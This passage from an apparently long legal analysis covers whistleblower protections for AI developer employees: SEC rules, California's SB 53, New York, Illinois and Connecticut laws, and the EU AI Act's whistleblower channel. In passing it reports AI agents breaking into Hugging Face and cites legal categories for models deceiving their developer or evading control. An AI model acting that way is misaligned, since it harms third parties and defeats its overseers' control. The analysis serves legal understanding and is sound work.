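Anthropic's standard severance agreements also had non-disparagement terms. In July 2024 one of its founders, Sam McCandlish, wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since June 1, that people who had signed them were free to say so, and that Anthropic would not enforce them. The company has since released a policy on reporting failures to comply with its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing dangerous capabilities. Such failures need not break any law, so the reporting policy covers more than the sample clause's "possible violation of law". It would not obviously cover a danger that the framework had missed.

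Anthropic has addressed the conflict between policy and contract more directly than OpenAI. AIWI reports that Anthropic has explicitly said non-disclosure and non-disparagement agreements cannot prevent safety-related whistleblowing. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for this in an index that AIWI dates to January 2026. OpenAI and Google got 7, while Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba got 0 because they had disclosed no such protection. A researcher who wanted to write to a foreign agency would still need to know whether Anthropic counts that as whistleblowing. OpenAI's list of authorities is more useful to her until she has found the right one, after which Anthropic's statement about contracts is more useful.

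### The 2026 dismissals

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, over their handling of confidential information. The company cited its policies but did not publicly identify a contract clause. A spokesperson said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). OpenAI later added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

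The researchers disagree. Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate a break-in by its AI agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Korbak said talking to METR was his job, as ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports. Balesni said he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email and reported it within minutes, according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026). Koch, who co-leads AIWI, and his two co-authors see the dismissals as evidence that companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. OpenAI has not published enough detail for an outsider to decide who is right.

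A carve-out for government agencies would not have settled the dispute, because METR is a private organization. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who explains that California law generally protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. Bullock thinks it probably shouldn't protect this kind of sharing. OpenAI's policy has the same limit, since its "outside authorities" are all public bodies. A developer that invites in outside evaluators therefore needs to tell its staff separately, in writing, what they may share with those evaluators.

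### A safety complaint under a securities rule

The people behind the 2024 complaint were worried mainly about AI. "You cannot build safe AGI in the dark," Kohn said in a statement quoted by Whistleblower Network News, referring to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks. But the rule he invoked protects reports to the SEC about securities violations. His letter tried to connect the two by citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which made every federal agency responsible for mitigating the technology's risks. The order gave the SEC a reason to prioritize the case, but it could not extend the rule to reports about dangerous models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

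The rule did fit the complaint about the contracts, because it prohibits agreements that discourage people from contacting the SEC, whatever the subject. The SEC could therefore have penalized OpenAI without forming an opinion on AI safety. It might also have required replacement wording like BlueLinx's, which doesn't limit the subject of a report and so would have incidentally helped people with safety concerns.

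The underlying safety concerns fit the SEC's whistleblower rule much less well. Grassley's letter cites a Washington Post report that OpenAI's safety team rushed tests designed to prevent catastrophic harm so that the company could launch GPT-4o in May 2024. The rule would have protected an employee who reported this at the time only if she had some reason to think that securities law was involved, for instance because OpenAI had told investors that its testing was thorough.

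Kohn advised people with AI safety concerns to file anonymously with the SEC or the CFTC. That is good advice where a securities or commodities violation is plausible, partly because the Supreme Court has held that the Dodd-Frank Act does not protect employees from retaliation if they report only inside the company. Filing with them does not help employees whose company has been reckless but honest with its investors. In May 2025 Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would ban retaliation against employees who disclose AI risks and make restrictive non-disclosure agreements unenforceable. Congress had not passed the bill as of AIWI's last update in 2026.

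## Reports to state attorneys general: California's SB 53 and other state laws

An employee whose company has been reckless but honest with its investors has little to tell the SEC. She might go instead to a state attorney general, the official who enforces a state's laws on the public's behalf. California's matters most, because most of the companies that build the most advanced AI models have their headquarters there, according to LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*. Suppose her contract contains the sample clause:

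> "Nothing in this Agreement prohibits Employee from providing information to the Securities and Exchange Commission or any other federal, state or local agency about a possible violation of law, to the extent permitted by law."

The clause probably covers a state attorney general as a recipient, because the office is a state agency in ordinary English. An employer who argued otherwise would have to explain which state bodies the clause does cover. It is harder to say whether the clause covers the subject of the report. If a tester finds that a model helps with biological weapons, but her company can lawfully release it, she does not clearly have information about "a possible violation of law". The clause's last six words add the circularity problem, since there may be no law that gives her a right to make the report.

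Since the start of 2026, California's SB 53 has given some employees that right, whatever their contracts provide.

### California law before SB 53

California's general whistleblower statute, *Section 1102.5* of the Labor Code (2024), covers employees in every industry. It bars employers from making, adopting or enforcing "any rule, regulation, or policy" that stops an employee from giving information to a government or law enforcement agency. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the information discloses a violation of a statute, rule or regulation. The section also bans retaliation, with a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, paid to the employee who suffered it.

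An engineer who thinks her company deceived consumers about a model's safety can rely on this section, but the tester cannot if no law forbids the release.

The section also lists rules, regulations and policies but not contracts. LawAI thought an early draft of SB 53 with the same wording would probably not cover an individual non-disclosure agreement that did not come from a broader company policy. A standard form that every new hire signs looks more like a policy, so most employees would have a decent argument that the section covers their agreement. Subdivision (g) is a bigger obstacle because it exempts both policies that protect trade secrets and an employer's actions against employees who disclose them. Most of an AI developer's unpublished test results might count as trade secrets.

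### What SB 53 requires

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. In January 2026, LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* listed only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known examples. The list is probably longer now, though developers do not usually publish how much computation they use in training.

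The statute also affects carve-outs indirectly, by making more conduct illegal. A frontier developer may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk from its models, and it must report certain safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. A large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. An employee who suspects a breach of any of these duties has information about "a possible violation of law", so the sample clause now covers reports that it did not cover in 2025, even though its wording has not changed.

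This may help the tester. If her company promised in its framework to hold back any model that helps with biological weapons, releasing one would break the law. But each company writes its own framework, so a company that promised less has fewer commitments it could violate.

Under SB 53, a frontier developer also may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" a rule, policy or contract that prevents a "covered employee" from disclosing certain information to certain recipients.

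A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Those incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of model weights that causes injury or property damage, loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer. LawAI notes that a broad reading could cover anyone who works on information security, since they guard the weights, while a narrow one might cover only part of the safety team. Developers must notify covered employees of their rights. One permitted method is an annual letter that each covered employee acknowledges, so anyone who receives it knows that the company considers them covered.

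SB 53's definition of "covered employee" does not mention former employees. Someone who signs a separation agreement while still on the payroll is covered when she signs. CBRE did not let employees sign their releases before their termination date, and an AI developer that did the same might argue that SB 53 no longer applied to the person signing. The argument seems weak because the legislature told courts to read the act liberally, but the definition does not rule it out.

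The permitted recipients are the attorney general, "a federal authority", a person with authority over the employee, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The act does not define "a federal authority". LawAI reads the term broadly but doubts that it includes members of Congress. It is also unclear whether the term includes CAISI, the federal body that tests AI models. The list omits journalists, the public, and the Office of Emergency Services, even though developers send their own incident reports to that office. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026), by two whistleblower lawyers, wrongly describes the act as banning agreements that stop employees from speaking publicly.

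The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer has violated SB 53's safety and transparency rules or that its work poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public because of a catastrophic risk. She does not have to prove the danger, and her belief can turn out to be wrong.

Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do one of the following:

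- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people can readily find elsewhere, lawful activity of the federal government, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. LawAI notes that the definition also excludes cyberattacks of any size that a person directs the model to carry out.

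### Contracts that conflict with the ban

A developer that relies on the sample clause probably violates SB 53 each time a covered employee signs its contract. The confidentiality clause forbids her to disclose test results, and the sample clause lifts that ban only for possible violations of law. The contract therefore still bars her from reporting a catastrophic danger that breaks no law, which SB 53 does not allow. No court seems to have ruled on this, but the conclusion follows fairly directly from the statute's text.

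SB 53 does not expressly void a confidentiality clause that prevents protected reports. By contrast, a federal whistleblower law for securities fraud provides that employees cannot waive their rights "by any agreement", and LawAI recommended that wording for AI laws. The difference may not matter much in court, because SB 53 forbids a developer to "enforce" such a clause. A developer that sued a covered employee over a protected report would be asking a judge to help it break the statute. Because the ban applies to enforcement, it also covers contracts signed before the act took effect. The rest of the confidentiality clause would remain in force, so the employee still could not take confidential test results to a competitor.

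A confidentiality clause could deter a covered employee from reporting, but SB 53 gives her some ways to challenge it. She can ask a California court for an injunction and need only show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The court must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees, and an appeal does not suspend the injunction. If she wins her suit, the court can order the developer to pay her legal fees. In a retaliation case, she must show that her report contributed to the developer's action against her. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

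The financial penalties are small. SB 53's contract provisions set no fine, and LawAI puts the maximum under existing labour law at $10,000 per violation, compared with $1 million for breaches of the act's transparency rules. The lawyers in Bloomberg Government complain that the act does not expressly let whistleblowers recover lost income or compensation for distress. LawAI thinks they could win damages in a retaliation suit anyway. The act preserves remedies under other state laws, which supports LawAI's view, but employees deciding whether to risk their jobs would want clearer protection.

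SB 53's wording is also weaker than the SEC rule's. Rule 21F-17(a) forbids any action to "impede" a report, while SB 53 forbids contracts that "prevent" one. A notice clause like Activision Blizzard's does not prevent anyone from calling the attorney general, and neither does an award waiver. Commissioner Peirce argued that a duty to notify the company is separate from the freedom to speak, and her argument would fit SB 53 better than it fit the SEC rule. An employee could answer that the act directs courts to interpret it liberally and to take chilling effects seriously. A developer can avoid this dispute by leaving out the notice clause.

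### Three people who fear the same release

Suppose a large developer's model gives expert-level help in making a pathogen that could kill thousands of people, and the company releases the model anyway. The company's framework permits the release, and the test summary it must publish is vague but not false. Three people who have seen the full test results think the release is a serious mistake, and each has signed a confidentiality agreement containing the sample clause.

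The first assesses biological risks for the company, so she is a covered employee on any reading. The sample clause does not clearly let her report, but SB 53 bars the company from using her contract to stop her from telling the attorney general. The test results give her reasonable cause for her belief. A report to the Office of Emergency Services would not have the same protection, because the general whistleblower statute protects reports there only if she suspects a violation. It is less clear what her report to the attorney general would achieve, since, as LawAI points out, the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene where nobody has broken the law. The office can pass her report to the governor, the legislature, the federal government or another state agency.

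The second is an engineer who makes training runs faster and saw the results in an internal document. Her job does not involve assessing or managing critical safety incidents, so SB 53 does not protect a report of the danger itself. Section 1102.5 and the sample clause would both cover a report that the published summary was misleading if she had reasonable cause to think so, but on these facts she does not, and her confidentiality clause still binds her. Her best option may be to raise the danger with a covered colleague. The colleague could report it, because SB 53 does not require covered employees to have discovered the information themselves, but he would then be taking the risk.

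The third works for an outside firm that the developer hired to test the model. He is not the developer's employee, so neither SB 53 nor the word "Employee" in the sample clause covers him. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, write that lawmakers cut protection for evaluation organizations at the last minute, and that non-disclosure agreements can therefore stop them from going to a regulator even when mass harm is imminent. Some contractors have a better claim to protection, but a specialist on a two-week testing contract does not. LawAI thinks that a contractor who works full-time for a single developer on a long contract could argue in court that he is an employee, and Section 1102.5 treats some companies that use agency workers as those workers' employer.

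The evaluator might have the best evidence of the three, since he has no stake in the product's success. A developer could also protect him by contract more easily than the other two, mostly by changing "Employee" to "any person bound by this Agreement."

### Arguments over the law's coverage

The San Francisco Public Press, a local news organization, compared versions of SB 53 and found that late amendments, made between September 2 and 5, 2025, had removed contractors, board members and most employees from its whistleblower protections. It also compared the bill with federal whistleblower laws for aviation, motor vehicles and railways, which protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard. The Signals Network, a non-profit that represents technology whistleblowers, had supported an early draft and called the narrowing "concerning".

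SB 53 lets covered employees report a danger that has not yet hurt anyone, as well as any violation of the act, so some of the criticism goes too far. The San Francisco Public Press concluded that the act generally protects people only after harm has occurred, apart from predictions of a catastrophe. It seems to have taken this from the definition of critical safety incidents, three of which require actual harm, but that definition determines which employees the act covers, not what they may report. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, told the paper that a whistleblower would have to "demonstrably prove" a minimum amount of damage, but the act requires only reasonable cause.

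Rosenberg is right that the threshold is hard to apply, though. A tester may be confident that a model would help a poisoner without knowing whether 20 people would die or 200. LawAI worries that this uncertainty will keep people quiet, and that the "single incident" requirement could exclude a model that kills hundreds of people separately over several months. New York's general whistleblower law covers a significant danger to even one person.

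Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the limits. He told the San Francisco Public Press that if too many people qualified for protection, more of them might use it unfairly against their employers, and that developers had a legitimate worry about trade secrets. The restriction should also lead to better-informed reports, an advantage LawAI lists, because staff who work on critical incidents are best able to judge a risk. This matters if the office receiving the reports has few AI experts. Ganz and Koch cite a survey by Koch's organization, AIWI, in which every respondent from a leading AI developer had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns, but they don't give the number of respondents. They also report that California's attorney general had announced plans to hire an AI expert.

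The trade secret argument only weakly supports the restriction to covered employees. SB 53 lets employees who assess biological risk report, and they probably know more valuable secrets than junior engineers do. The secrets are at risk only if they leave the attorney general's office, which depends on how the office handles reports, not on the sender's job title. The argument from quality is better, but it supports sorting reports after they arrive more than letting a contract block them. It hardly applies to outside evaluators, since developers hire them for their expertise.

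### New York, Illinois and Connecticut

Three other states had passed laws on advanced AI models by the end of 2026, and they treat contracts quite differently.

| State | Contracts the AI law bans | Lawful dangers the ban covers | In force from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Those that prevent covered employees from reporting | Catastrophic risk | January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Those that allow the developer to punish employees for reporting | Catastrophic risk, without the "evading control" category | October 1, 2026 |
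| Illinois | Those that prevent covered employees from reporting | Catastrophic risk and any "substantial and specific danger" | January 1, 2027 |
| New York | None | None | Not applicable |

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act has no whistleblower protections comparable to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut enacts sweeping AI law* (2026). The state relies on its general whistleblower law, which protects workers who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". That law also covers contractors, so an outside evaluator in New York may be better protected from retaliation than one in California. It prohibits retaliation but does not require developers to change their confidentiality clauses.

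Illinois's governor signed its law on July 6, 2026. Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) describes it as modelled on the California and New York acts. The contract ban in the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 0538* nearly copies California's but adds one recipient, the state agency that handles incident reports. Both states forbid contracts that prevent covered employees from making disclosures protected by the state's general whistleblower law, but this copied provision has a much larger effect in Illinois. California's general law protects only reports of suspected violations, while Illinois's also protects a good-faith report to any government agency about a "substantial and specific danger" to employees, public health or safety, with no minimum number of deaths. An Illinois developer's contract will therefore have to let a covered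 employee report a model that might kill five people.

Enforcement in Illinois looks weaker. The act's main penalty section does not list the contract ban among the violations that carry a fine, and the act creates no private right to sue. An employee who suffers retaliation would have to rely on the general whistleblower law, which the legislature amended to mention the AI act. That law also protects employees outside the covered group, including those who report a danger that breaks no law.

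Connecticut's governor signed its law on May 27, 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive AI Regulation* (2026). Davis Polk's *Connecticut's AI legislation* reports that the law's whistleblower provisions "largely mirror" SB 53 and prohibit retaliation against covered employees. The wording of the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026) is narrower. It forbids a rule, policy or contract that says the developer may punish an employee for reporting. A confidentiality clause that forbids disclosure but mentions no punishment might comply. A clause threatening dismissal or the loss of severance for any disclosure probably would not, unless it had an exception for reporting. The maximum penalty is $1,000 per violation, a very small sum for a large developer.

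### Employees outside California

SB 53 does not limit covered employees to people who live in California, but LawAI explains that California's whistleblower law governs only employees whose employment contract is under California law. A safety researcher in Seattle or London would therefore first need to check which law her contract names as governing. Even a clause that names California does not guarantee coverage, because a court might also consider where she works.

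The sample clause is more useful to a researcher than SB 53 in one respect, because "any other federal, state or local agency" includes agencies outside her own state. A researcher in Texas who suspects her employer has made false statements in breach of SB 53 can write to California's attorney general without breaking her contract. The clause would not stop her employer from dismissing her, and it would probably not let her report a danger that breaks no law.

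Employees in California cannot be sure of keeping SB 53 either. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the US attorney general to sue to overturn state AI regulations, according to the San Francisco Public Press. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September 2026 Senate draft that would also override state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law. If Congress overrode its whistleblower provisions or a court struck them down, covered employees would have only their contracts and the general whistleblower law. A carve-out that expressly permitted reports of catastrophic risk would survive, because the employer's promise does not depend on a state regulation.

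### Trade secrets and the federal immunity

An employee who reports to the attorney general may want to attach a document that contains trade secrets, such as a test report. Disclosing a trade secret can lead to a lawsuit or even a criminal charge. But since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose one in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law", as quoted by LawAI.

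The federal immunity helps most when Section 1102.5 may not protect a disclosure. If the engineer suspects that the published summary is false and sends the attorney general the internal results that contradict it, the trade secret exception in Section 1102.5 may leave her without protection from retaliation, but the company cannot successfully sue her under trade secret law. The outside evaluator has the same immunity because the federal statute also covers people who are not employees.

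The immunity does not protect employees from dismissal, and its wording covers liability under trade secret law but not claims for breach of contract. A court might well refuse to let an employer use a contract to get around the immunity, but employees would be safer with a carve-out that expressly allows them to disclose documents. Many confidentiality agreements include a notice of the immunity because an employer that omits it cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from the employee in a federal trade secret case. Readers can easily mistake this notice for a general permission to report safety concerns.

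The federal immunity also requires a suspected violation of law, so it does not cover a covered employee who reports a lawful but catastrophic danger, even though she is the person SB 53 protects most clearly. Read literally, the same requirement applies to documents she shows her own lawyer. SB 53 does not repeat the trade secret exception in Section 1102.5, so she could argue that suing her over a protected report is illegal retaliation. But the developer could sue under federal law, and it is uncertain how far a state statute can restrict that. If she honestly suspects that the company has also broken one of SB 53's transparency rules, she has reason to report that too, because the immunity would then cover the documents she needs to show it.

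### Hazardous detail and broader carve-outs

Developers have real reasons to resist a carve-out for every safety concern. LawAI warns that a law protecting all disclosures about advanced models would let a company steal a rival's model weights by hiring someone who had access to them. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce it.

Both dangers come from disclosures to competitors or the public. A confidential report to an attorney general creates much less risk, and SB 53 reduces it further by exempting covered employees' reports from California's public records law. The attorney general must also "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety before passing a report on. But the act does not require the office to use a secure channel for reports or to keep the whistleblower's identity from her employer. Illinois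 tried to copy the public records exemption, but its statute refers to employee reports made under Section 30, while the whistleblower provisions are in Section 20. A court would probably treat this as a drafting mistake, but until one does, Illinois developers have some reason to worry that their employees' reports could be released under the state's public records law.

A contract can deal with these risks by limiting what an employee sends, without limiting which dangers she may report. An attorney general does not need model weights to open an inquiry, and almost never needs working instructions for a pathogen. The tester could describe the test, its result, the date and the people who decided to release the model. Omitting hazardous detail would make her report harder to verify, which matters because Ganz and Koch are surely right that the office must be able to check a claim about bioweapons.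 The carve-out could therefore let her supply that detail when an official asks for it and provides a secure way to send it. Until then, the company would keep control of its most dangerous information.

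## Reports to the EU AI Office

California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company lawfully releases a dangerous model. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission (the EU's executive body), is better placed, because the EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risks those models create. The Act covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, according to the scope provision reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

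An engineer in San Francisco may therefore know about an infringement that officials in Brussels would want to hear about. Her contract might contain the sample clause, which permits reports to "the Securities and Exchange Commission or any other federal, state or local agency".

The AI Office is not a federal, state or local agency in the ordinary American sense, so the clause appears to leave her bound. The clause refers to such agencies after the words "the Securities and Exchange Commission or any other", which suggests that the drafter had American bodies in mind. It does not mention the United States, so she could argue that it also covers foreign federal agencies, such as Germany's Federal Office of Justice, which receives whistleblowers' reports. Even that reading would not cover the AI Office, since the EU is not a federation.

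The clause allows the subject of her report, since "a possible violation of law" can include a violation of European law, such as an infringement of the AI Act. But it does not allow the AI Office as a recipient. This is the reverse of the problem with California's attorney general.

Some carve-outs use broader words, such as "any governmental agency" or, in Two Sigma's case, "any governmental agency or entity". The AI Office enforces legislation, so "governmental" describes it reasonably well, and "entity" avoids an argument about whether the Office, as part of the Commission, counts as an agency. The employer could reply that "governmental" in an American contract refers only to American government. Courts sometimes read general words that way. In Small v. United States (2005), the Supreme Court held that "any court" in a firearms statute meant any American court. But that decision relied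 on an assumption about what Congress usually has in mind, whereas courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the company that wrote it. The employee probably has the better argument, but she would have to make it after sending the report.

The SEC's cases give companies no reason to fix this. Even the replacement paragraph the SEC accepted from BlueLinx has the same limit.

### How the Whistleblower Directive overrides a contract

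European law does not depend on the company writing a good carve-out. It prevents the confidentiality clause from working against a protected report.

Under Article 87 of the AI Act, the Whistleblower Directive "shall apply to the reporting of infringements of this Regulation" and to the protection of people who report them (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 87*). A directive sets out what EU member states' own laws must achieve, so an employee's rights come mostly from national legislation, with the directive setting the minimum.

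The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) has three provisions that matter most here:

- Article 6(4) gives people who report to EU institutions, bodies, offices or agencies the same protection as people who report to a national authority. The AI Office is part of an EU institution, so a report to it should count.
- Under Article 21(2), someone who makes a protected report has not breached "any restriction on disclosure of information" and incurs no liability for the report.
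- Article 24 requires member states to ensure that no "agreement, policy, form or condition of employment" can waive or limit these rights.

Article 21 also lets the employee seek dismissal of a lawsuit over trade secrets, copyright or defamation. If the employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, such as a demotion, the court must presume that the employer was retaliating unless the employer proves otherwise.

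Article 23 is the nearest European equivalent of Rule 21F-17(a), because it requires member states to penalize anyone who hinders or tries to hinder a report. A notice clause like Activision Blizzard's might well fall under it, although the directive does not mention such clauses.

To get this protection, a person must, among other conditions, have acquired the information in a work-related context. The directive defines this broadly to include employees, self-employed people, shareholders, board members, trainees, staff of contractors and suppliers, former workers and job applicants. The outside evaluator whom SB 53 leaves unprotected would qualify if European law governed his work.

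A whistleblower must also have reasonable grounds to believe that her information is true and concerns a breach that the directive covers. She can still qualify if she turns out to be wrong. The breach can be one that is "very likely to occur", or conduct that defeats a rule's purpose without violating its wording. She does not have to raise the matter inside the company first.

Finally, she must have reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure is necessary to reveal the breach. Sending a test report would usually meet this condition, but sending model weights would not. The directive does not override rules on classified information or legal privilege. Somebody can also still be prosecuted for committing a separate crime to get the information, such as breaking into a colleague's account.

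The protection is weakest in national law, because the directive lists the EU laws it covers and the AI Act did not amend that list. A national statute that copied the list might therefore not mention the AI Act, and the employee would have to rely on Article 87 directly. She would have a good argument, because the AI Act, as an EU regulation, applies in every member state without national legislation. Her employer could answer that Article 87 only refers to a directive, and that a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies.

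In a guide to the directive written before August 2026, Koivula and Koch warned that some member states might be slow to extend their whistleblower laws to AI Act infringements. They also cite a 2024 Commission report that found several states needed to improve their protections against retaliation. How far Article 87 can protect whistleblowers in a country with a defective statute seems to be untested.

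### When a safety concern is also an alleged infringement

The directive protects reports about breaches of law, so an employee with a safety concern needs to connect it to a legal duty. Article 55 of the AI Act makes this fairly easy for the most capable models. It applies to providers (roughly, developers that put a model on the market) of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of SB 53's threshold.

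Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. This goes further than SB 53, which mostly holds a large developer to its own safety framework. An employee who reports that her company has not done enough to stop a model from helping someone make a weapon is therefore also alleging a breach of Article 55. Koivula and Koch give the example of an employee who reports that such a model has inadequate cybersecurity.

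An allegation can be as specific as the steps in the EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary document describing one way to comply with the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part, which requires signatories to identify a model's systemic risks, analyse each one and decide whether the risks are acceptable before they release the model. If the risks are not acceptable, the company must add safeguards and assess the model again.

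Signatories also promise to report serious incidents by fixed deadlines. They normally have two days if their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights, and ten for a death. An employee may know that the company skipped a test or missed a deadline, even if she is unsure how dangerous the model is.

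This changes the position of the tester whose company releases a model that helps with biological weapons, even if the release breaks no American law. If the company also sells the model in Europe without adequate safeguards, she has reasonable grounds to suspect a breach of Article 55. If the company responds that the risk is acceptable under its framework, she can tell the AI Office why she thinks its justification is poor, because the Code requires signatories to justify their criteria for acceptable risk. Her case would be weaker if the company had tested the model thoroughly and added sensible safeguards, and she disagreed only with its judgment of the remaining risk.

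Some serious dangers still fall outside the Act. Suppose a developer trains a model purely for research and has no plans to release it. A member of the safety team discovers that it gives expert help with making a pathogen and that dozens of colleagues can copy its weights. The AI Act, as reproduced by the Emerging Technology Observatory, excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. She therefore has no clear infringement to report, and the directive probably does not protect her.

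The answer is less clear if the company uses the model internally, for instance to write its software. Koivula and Koch say it is uncertain whether risks that arise only from internal deployment would qualify. The Code asks signatories to assess risks throughout a model's life, including during development. That helps an employee if the company is about to release the model in Europe, because she can report a breach that is very likely to occur. She has much less to rely on if the company intends never to release the model.

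### The AI Office's reporting tool

The AI Office launched an online channel for whistleblowers in November 2025. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* is for reports from people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose models, or of AI systems that the office supervises. Whistleblowers can write in any official EU language and attach documents.

A whistleblower can remain anonymous throughout the process. She gets a secure inbox where she can follow the progress of her report and answer questions from the AI Office, which would have no way to question the sender of an anonymous letter.

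According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three designated staff members receive all the reports and need the whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI is enthusiastic about the channel, but it advised on the channel's policies and acknowledges that it cannot verify how well the protections work in practice. According to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026), the office confirms receipt within seven working days, decides within fourteen whether it can handle the case, and provides feedback within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances.

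The tool cannot stop a company from guessing who sent a test result that only a few people saw. But the directive protects someone whose employer identifies her after an anonymous report, if she meets the usual conditions.

The AI Office also accepts reports that the directive does not protect. AIWI quotes the Commission as welcoming information about possible violations of the AI Act and "any other activities that could endanger fundamental rights, health, or public trust". The employee worried about the research model could submit her finding, and the office might be very interested. But if the finding is not about a breach, the directive does not release her from her confidentiality clause, and she could easily assume from the office's invitation that she is legally allowed to share it.

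When the Commission launched the tool, it warned that people reporting possible AI Act violations had "no legal protection against retaliation by your employer for breaching non-disclosure agreements" (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, 2025). That protection would begin on August 2, 2026. AIWI thought the Commission was too cautious, because the directive already covered product safety and the AI Act is arguably a product safety law. Pingen likewise notes that some reports involving product safety, consumer protection, privacy or information security could already qualify for protection.

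The Commission's main page about the tool describes anonymity and confidentiality at some length but does not mention legal protection. An employee who read only that page would not learn whether she could safely break her confidentiality agreement.

### What has applied since August 2026

The directive has applied to reports of AI Act infringements since August 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on July 27. It delayed the Act's main requirements for high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. But it did not amend Article 87 or change the date it began to apply. The law firm Heuking (2026) writes that the regulation left the provisions for general-purpose models fundamentally unchanged.

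The Omnibus also restates that the Commission has exclusive competence over general-purpose models, which makes the AI Office the natural recipient of a report about one. Koivula and Koch nonetheless expected employees to get the strongest protection by reporting to a national authority, which could then refer the case to the Commission. Their caution is understandable because national whistleblower laws are designed around national authorities. Still, Article 6(4) is meant to protect employees equally whichever route they choose, and they can use both. A national authority that lacks the power to deal with a report has to pass it on to one that has it.

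People who reported before August 2026 have less certain protection. Suppose an engineer used the tool in March and her employer dismissed her for doing so in October. She could argue that the directive covers the dismissal because it happened after the protection began. The employer could argue that the report was unprotected when she made it. Neither Article 87 nor the directive clearly settles this.

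### What the Code of Practice asks of developers

The Code of Practice has two provisions on whistleblowers, both in a list of signs that a company has a "healthy risk culture". One is that the company tells workers about its whistleblower protection policy every year and makes the policy easy to find. The other is that it does not retaliate against anyone who gives competent authorities information about systemic risks from its models, if the person has reasonable grounds to believe the information.

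The provision on retaliation is broader than the directive in that it covers information about systemic risks whether or not anyone has broken the law. It also lists "legal action" as a form of retaliation, which would include suing an employee for breaching a confidentiality clause. It applies to anyone who acquired the information through work for the company, wherever they live.

But signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture, and the Code lists the two provisions only as "examples of indicators", joined to the others by "and/or". A company could sign the Code and point to different indicators, such as staff surveys. The Code also does not call for companies to amend their contracts. If a signatory sued an employee over a report, the employee could show the AI Office the lawsuit as evidence of a poor risk culture, but she probably could not enforce the Code herself.

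In a statement accompanying the final version, the independent experts who led the drafting of the chapter said that whistleblower protection remained a gap in the law. They recommended a dedicated AI Office channel that would give whistleblowers the same rights as national channels do, including deadlines for responses and clarity about disclosing trade secrets. The AI Office has since created the channel. AIWI reports that the Office voluntarily adopted the confidentiality standards that the directive sets for national authorities, which no other EU-level body had done.

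### One concern in Paris and San Francisco

Suppose an American developer cuts short its tests for biological risk to meet a launch date, then sells the model in Europe. Two researchers on the testing team know this. One works in Paris for the French subsidiary under a French-law contract, and the other works in San Francisco under a California-law contract. Both contracts contain the sample clause. The researchers each want to send the AI Office an internal report showing which tests the company skipped.

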